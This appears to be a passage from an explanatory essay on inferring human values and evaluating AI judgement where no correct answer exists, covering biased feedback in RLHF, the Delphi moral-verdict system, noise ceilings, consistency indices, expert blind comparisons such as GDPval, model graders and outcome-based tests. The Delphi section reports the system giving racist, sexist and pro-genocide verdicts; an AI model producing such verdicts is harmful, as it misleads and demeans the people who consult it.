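When the assumption is right, a bias can help reveal what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who could reach either of two rewards by passing close to a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice reveals nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

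*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to spot likely biases in people's comparisons of answers. The method lowers β for those comparisons, so that they have less influence on the reward model. One of the biases is the conjunction fallacy. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues made most of the training comparisons favour the biased answer, and their method still produced models that chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it.

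The researchers used questions with correct or clearly less biased answers, and they also used those answers to tune the method. For the thief and the bystander, the language model's output would determine whether favouring the bystander counts as a bias, so the system would follow the language model's ranking of moral merit instead of the medic's. Prospect theory does not settle such questions either, because it describes how people weigh losses and gains rather than how they should.

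### Asking people what they endorse

The developer could also show people the choices they made and ask which ones they endorse on reflection. This assumes that reflection brings people closer to their own values, and doesn't just lead them to agree with the last argument they heard.

A problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais gives some reason to doubt that people agree on which choices are mistakes. People first choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many choose the sure $1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. A person who gave each of the three outcomes a fixed value and weighted it by its probability could not consistently prefer both. Armstrong and Mindermann cite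 a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what the rational answer was. People disagreed, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

The AI proxy for end-of-life care raised the same doubt when people accepted recommendations that contradicted their earlier choices.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that preferences result from experience, social learning and people's conclusions about themselves, and that they keep changing. It rejects the idea that fixed preferences underlie behaviour. If this is right, reflection helps to create the values it is supposed to reveal.

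Even so, people's considered answers are useful to a developer who wants to build a system those people will endorse. The developer could present arguments for both sides, vary their order and ask again a few weeks later. An answer that stays the same is more trustworthy than one given right after a persuasive explanation, although it could still rest on a false belief.

### Delphi and the crowd's verdicts

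Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, predicts how people would judge everyday situations, but many took its answers as moral advice. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgements from crowd workers, which they called a "moral textbook". When a user types in a situation, Delphi returns a short verdict, such as that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On new situations, its verdicts matched the crowd workers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time.

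The public sent Delphi more than four million queries and soon found its weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Delphi also gave visitors racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts, and the website added a disclaimer within days. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi also did poorly on unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

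*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested Delphi on 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned people of low social status or from regions in conflict. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have described a world in which poor people are often denied their rights.

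To count these answers as errors, the researchers had to assume that everyone has all these rights. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it cannot be inferred from the crowd's verdicts alone. Further training on corrected answers to questions from the public, many about race and gender, reduced the errors from 1.3% to 0.7%. In another version, the researchers combined Delphi's verdicts with ten written moral principles. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

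Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that such a system is "unsafe at any accuracy". Calling an action wrong implies that people ought not to do it, whatever the system's designers intended. They also object to treating the average opinion as the correct one. Averaging many guesses of an ox's weight works because the ox has a weight, but ethics has nothing comparable to measure. Majorities have also accepted slavery and prejudice against Roma people. Moral views change through debate, and people cannot debate with a fixed model. Some of Delphi's verdicts weren't about morality at all, such as its verdict that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad".

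In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants. They said they did not necessarily endorse those judgements and that Delphi was not ready to be an authoritative guide. They still defended learning from many people's verdicts, arguing that this leaves less room for the researchers' own values and that people's moral views have much in common. They agreed that the crowd's prejudices need correcting, and cited the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other.

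This is a good defence of Delphi as research, since an opinion poll can report that most people disapprove of something without telling anyone how to behave. But Delphi's answers did not look like poll results. "Most of the US crowd workers we asked would call this wrong" would have been clearer than "it's wrong". Talat and colleagues' objection to averaging still applies strongly to using Delphi for advice. The 92.8% figure does not refute it, because it measures only agreement with the crowd.

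### Judgement without stakes

Some critics deny that a model's output is judgement at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that human judgement involves experience, emotions, goals and values, and meets resistance from the world and other people when it goes wrong. In their view, a language model only produces likely continuations of text and has nothing at stake. They want humans to remain responsible for judgement. Talat and colleagues similarly argue that crowd workers can answer for their own verdicts but have no control over the new ones a model produces from them.

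These may be good reasons not to call a model's output judgement, but they do not settle whether its decisions are good. Goldberg's formulas had nothing at stake, and most of them predicted diagnoses better than the clinicians they copied. Having something at stake can also make judgement worse, for example if a medic refers every patient to hospital for fear of a complaint. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also point out that a model reading a transcript may miss sarcasm or a threat because it cannot hear the speaker's tone. This is a more practical weakness, and researchers can test for it, but a person reading the same transcript can't hear the tone either.

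Accountability matters more when there is no right answer. A hospital can use biopsies to check a system that reads scans. No such test can show whether a system should have treated the thief before the bystander, so the bystander's family can only ask someone to justify the decision. Watching the system make more decisions may not reveal its reasons. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that nobody can infer from behaviour alone how fair or harmful an AI system takes its own decisions to be. In one of their examples, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. Observers still can't tell which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug for blood pressure, because two different models of the disease fit everything they have seen. A hospital that used AI for triage would therefore need a person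 with the authority to explain the policy, overrule the system and answer for the result, even if the system decided as well as the hospital's best medics.

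## Testing a system when there is no correct answer to compare with

A hospital responsible for a system's triage decisions will want to test the system first. Without correct answers, the hospital can check whether the system agrees with medics, whether it is consistent, whether experts prefer its work, and what happens to the patients. A system can pass any one of these tests and still be poor in ways that the test doesn't measure.

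### Agreement and the noise ceiling

Suppose a medic rates 60 casualties for priority, rates them again a month later, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.49. No model of this medic could match the ratings perfectly, because each rating is partly noise. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach.

To calculate it, they treat each rating as a stable opinion plus noise that changes from one occasion to the next. The correlation between the two occasions is then the share of the variation that comes from the stable opinion, here 49%. A model that knew the stable opinion exactly would correlate with one set of ratings at the square root of that share:

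noise ceiling = √0.49 = 0.70.

A model that scores 0.65 is therefore close to the limit. It accounts for 0.65², or 42%, of the variation in the ratings, and no model could account for more than 49%. It also predicts the medic's ratings better than the medic's own earlier ratings do, because the earlier ratings contain noise too.

Averaging repeated ratings raises the ceiling. If two sets of ratings correlate at *r* and the researcher averages *k* sets, then

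noise ceiling = √[*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)],

which gives 0.89 for four sets. For choices, the ceiling is how often people make their usual choice. On the divisive kidney pairs in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, that was about 87% of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual choice would be wrong about one time in eight.

The ceiling is only an estimate. With 60 casualties, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.66, which puts the ceiling between 0.52 and 0.81. If the medic remembers some of the first ratings, the estimate will be too high. The ceiling also depends on whose ratings the researcher compares. Repeated ratings by one medic give the ceiling for a model of that medic. The correlation between different medics gives a lower ceiling for a model that gives everyone the same answer, but a model steered to each medic can exceed it.

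A model at the ceiling has copied everything stable in the medic's judgement, including any prejudice, so a fairer model would score worse.

### Consistency without good judgement

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a test of expertise that needs neither right answers nor other people's opinions. They started from the idea that an expert should tell different cases apart and treat identical cases alike. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which builds on earlier work by the statistician William Cochran, is

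CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

Discrimination is the variance of the judge's average ratings for different cases, multiplied by the number of ratings per case. Inconsistency is the average variance of repeated ratings of the same case. In this invented example, two medics each rate three casualties twice. One rates them by severity, though not very consistently, and the other by how loudly they shout.

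| | Goes by severity | Goes by shouting |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, bleeding heavily | 74, 66 | 21, 19 |
| Broken leg | 54, 46 | 81, 79 |
| Cuts and bruises | 34, 26 | 51, 49 |
| Discrimination | 800 | 1,800 |
| Inconsistency | 32 | 2 |
| CWS | 25 | 900 |

The medic who ranks casualties by their shouting puts the dying one last and scores 36 times as high. The calculation doesn't depend on what the medic is responding to, so any rule will pass if the medic applies it consistently.

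A low score is more informative, because a medic who gives the same casualty very different ratings has no settled policy to copy, or at least none that the case descriptions reveal. The researcher still has to choose cases that differ in urgency, because a good medic will give similar ratings to equally urgent casualties.

The index needs some adjustment for AI. A language model set to pick its most probable output will normally answer the same question the same way every time, so its inconsistency is zero and its score is infinite, whatever it has learned. A developer can instead measure inconsistency by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the order of the casualties, as Tong and colleagues did when they reversed each pair of papers. But someone has to decide which details shouldn't matter. Most medics would agree that a casualty's name is irrelevant, but they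 would not agree on whether the casualty's unit is.

### Asking people to predict each other's answers

When most people are wrong, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way around this in 2017. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

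Suppose 100 clinicians review a newborn's case and say whether the baby has an infection. Sixty-five see nothing wrong, answer no, and expect 90% of their colleagues to do the same. The other 35 recognise a subtle sign and answer yes. They know that many colleagues miss this sign, so they expect 75% to answer no.

1. The average prediction for "no" is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 75%, or about 85%. The average prediction for "yes" is about 15%.
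2. The actual shares are 65% for "no" and 35% for "yes".
3. "Yes" is 20 points more popular than people predicted, so the method chooses it, although it lost the vote.

The method works here because the clinicians who recognise the sign can also foresee the common mistake, while those who make the mistake don't know they have missed anything. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested it on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

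Prelec had used the same idea in 2004 to reward people for honest answers. Under this scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, each person's score has two parts. One rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer. The other, called the information score, is

ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean, which gives 13.8% for "yes" and 84.4% for "no". Those who answered yes score ln(0.35 / 0.138), or 0.93. Those who answered no score ln(0.65 / 0.844), or −0.26. Prelec proved that when everyone else answers honestly, a person can expect the highest score by being honest too. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same expectations and treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

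Prelec designed the scheme for subjective questions, so a researcher can use it where nobody could check the answers. But an honest opinion isn't necessarily correct. Suppose 65 medics would treat the thief first, 35 would treat the bystander, and their predictions are the same as the clinicians'. The bystander is now the surprisingly popular choice because more medics favour the bystander than their colleagues expected, perhaps since those who do rarely admit to departing from protocol. This doesn't show that the 35 have noticed a fact that the others missed, as it may for the newborn. Both methods are most useful when there is a truth that only some people can see.

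### Blind comparison by experts

Experts can often say which of two pieces of work is better without agreeing on what makes it better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built for OpenAI, uses this kind of judgement. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing the accounts of a concert tour, come from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and the finished work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled human and AI versions, taking over an hour for each comparison.

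The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

Counting ties as successes slightly inflates these figures. If two equally good experts tied 10% of the time, each would win or tie 55% of comparisons, so a model would need to score 55%, rather than 50%, to match a professional.

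The comparisons were also not completely blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style, so an expert might have recognised OpenAI's dashes or Claude's habit of writing in the first person. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Readers who suspect that a text came from an AI may think less of it, as may have happened with the Czech verse, but experts who like AI could rate it more highly.

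Experts respond to appearance as well as substance. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. A well-presented report may deserve to win, but an expert who compares two reports for an hour does not see what happens to a client who follows them. Similarly, the reviewers who preferred a language model's research ideas did not see what happened when the ideas were carried out.

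GDPval also leaves out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, and its instructions supply the full context, which a professional would normally have to find. Its results therefore provide little evidence about intuitive judgement, though developers could use the same method to study it.

### Asking whether the work is good enough to use

Comparing two pieces of work always produces a winner or a tie, even if nobody would use either. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead set a fixed standard for one of its tasks, in which models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this work as part of METR's latest measurements of skills that matter for AI research.

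The researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the models are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings show progress but can't easily show its speed. For tasks with checkable answers, METR can measure the length of task that models complete, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and METR researcher Matt Putz called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify."

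METR's researchers would use the designs, so they are well placed to judge whether a design is useful to them. But they could reject a good design because it was unfamiliar. A developer could check for this by running a sample of the rejected designs, much as Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas.

### Model graders

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model grader to compare work the way their experts did. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

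The five-point gap doesn't show how much the grader could improve, because a grader may be able to agree with an expert more than 71% of the time. Suppose that there are no ties and that in every comparison each expert has an 82% chance of choosing the better-liked version. Two experts will then agree 0.82² + 0.18² of the time, or about 71%, but a grader that always chose the better-liked version would agree with an expert 82% of the time. If instead the experts are unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 71% of the time, but no grader could agree with them more often than that. Collecting several experts' verdicts on each comparison would distinguish these two cases.

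Model graders can also agree with one another for the wrong reasons. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a small Gemini model to compare AI work on GDPval tasks with an expert's version. As a check, three models from different companies graded the same work, and any two of them gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the 71% for experts, because the grader in this study also received a rubric. Even perfect agreement among the models would not show that experts agreed with them, since all three models could, for example, favour longer reports.

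Model graders can agree with people much less when answers are open-ended. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can foresee scientific advances. In one kind of question, a model proposed a way to solve a scientific problem and a model grader scored the proposal from 0 to 10. On 60 examples, the grader's scores correlated with people's at only 0.34.

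With so few examples, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.55. The measured correlation of 0.34 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. If two people's scores correlated at 0.16, the noise ceiling for predicting one person's scores would be 0.40, and 0.34 would be close to it. If they correlated at 0.64, the ceiling would be 0.80 and the grader would be poor.

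A grader this weak could still be useful for comparing models. Random errors largely cancel out over the thousands of proposals in the test, so a difference between two models' averages may be real even if the score for any one proposal is unreliable. But systematic errors remain however many proposals are graded. For example, if the grader gives higher scores for technical detail, a model that writes more of it will get a higher average.

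Wu and colleagues could compare the proposals with what scientists went on to do. The models' proposals scored between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility, but no model scored above 3.3 for resembling the approach that succeeded. Questions with definite outcomes, which need no grader, showed a similar gap. GPT-5.4 picked the successful approach from four options 79.2% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49.1% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". A developer who measured only how plausible the proposals sounded would have greatly overestimated the models' ability to forecast.

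Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. A developer should therefore compare a model grader with several people on the same kind of task before relying on it, and repeat the comparison after training a system against the grader. If the grader's confidence is informative, as it was for the journal models, people could review only the cases where its confidence is low.

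### Why acceptance is weak evidence of quality

The In the Moment program measures trust and willingness to delegate, which show whether people accept a system, but people can accept a system even when it is plainly wrong. *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (Mitts, 2025) describes interviews with eight people and a survey of 1,515 about short videos. One kind of question, like a shell game, required the viewer to keep track of a hidden object. Participants answered for themselves and then saw an AI's answers, some of which were wrong.

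Participants often assumed that the AI's wrong answers were right. When they disagreed with the AI, they sometimes doubted their own judgement or found a reason why it might have answered as it did. Anyone could find the right answers to these questions by watching the video again. A medic who doubts a triage decision has no such way to check it, and may defer to the AI even more easily.

A developer can record people's own decisions first, as Sim and colleagues did, and can also include some clearly bad decisions. If people accept those as readily as the rest, their acceptance is weak evidence of the system's quality.

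### Outcomes that appear only for the option chosen

When a decision has measurable consequences, they are the best check on whether a system improves on people. But people usually see only what followed from the option they chose. In the United States, for example, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Records show whether a released defendant came back to court or was arrested for another crime, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

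A judge sees things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Jailed defendants may therefore be more dangerous than released defendants with similar records. If we use the released defendants to estimate what the jailed ones would have done, an algorithm that would release the jailed ones could appear safer than it is.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made use of the fact that some judges in New York City are more lenient than others, although chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Their comparison works like this, with invented numbers:

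1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The two groups are alike, because chance decided who went to which judge.
2. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and "jails" them on paper.
3. That leaves 80 defendants, all of whom were really released, so the records show what each of them did.
4. The researchers compare their crimes with those of the 80 whom the strict judge released. If the algorithm's group committed fewer, it chose better than the strict judge did.

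This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, but it can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge. To estimate the effect of letting the algorithm make every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in those missing outcomes. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

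Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that judges may care about things the chosen outcome leaves out. A judge may release a parent with a steady job partly because jail would harm the children. An algorithm that beats this judge at preventing crime may do so by giving no weight to that harm.

Triage has both problems. If a medic treats the thief first and the bystander dies, nobody knows who would have lived if the medic had treated the bystander first. A hospital could compare medics who see similar patients by chance, as the researchers compared judges. For research funding, Si and colleagues avoided the problem by having someone carry out every idea in their sample. Neither approach would settle how much the bystander's good deed should count.

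### A test of "intuition" with the answers built in

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) measures a skill that Eisner calls "intuition", but it is different from judgement where there is no clearly correct answer. Models receive a set of letters, receipts and logbook notes that contain a hidden logic puzzle, with no question attached. To succeed, a model has to notice the puzzle, solve it and take the action that the documents' own rules require. The best of 25 leading models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 80.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 22.0% of the time, despite recovering most of the facts.

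Noticing an unstated problem is a valuable skill and resembles part of what the nurses did when they sensed that a newborn was ill. But a program proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution before any model sees it, so a model can succeed by explicit reasoning, and its answer is either right or wrong. A perfect score would therefore not show how a model decides when two answers are both defensible. Eisner also has no human results to compare with.

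### Which test suits which goal

The table matches each test to the four goals for a model of judgement.

| Test | Predict | Agree | Accept | Improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's new decisions, against the noise ceiling | Yes | Only for that person | No | No |
| Several people's decisions, against their agreement with each other | For the group | Yes | No | No |
| Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index | No | No | No | Can expose inconsistency, but not a bad rule |
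| Surprisingly popular answers | No | No | No | If some people can see a hidden truth |
| Blind comparison by experts | No | Partly | Yes, for the experts | If experts can recognise better work |
| Model grader | No | If it tracks people | If it tracks people | If its scores track real success |
| Trust and delegation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Later outcomes | No | No | No | Yes, for whatever the outcome measures |
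| Puzzles with built-in answers | No | No | No | Only where there is a right answer |
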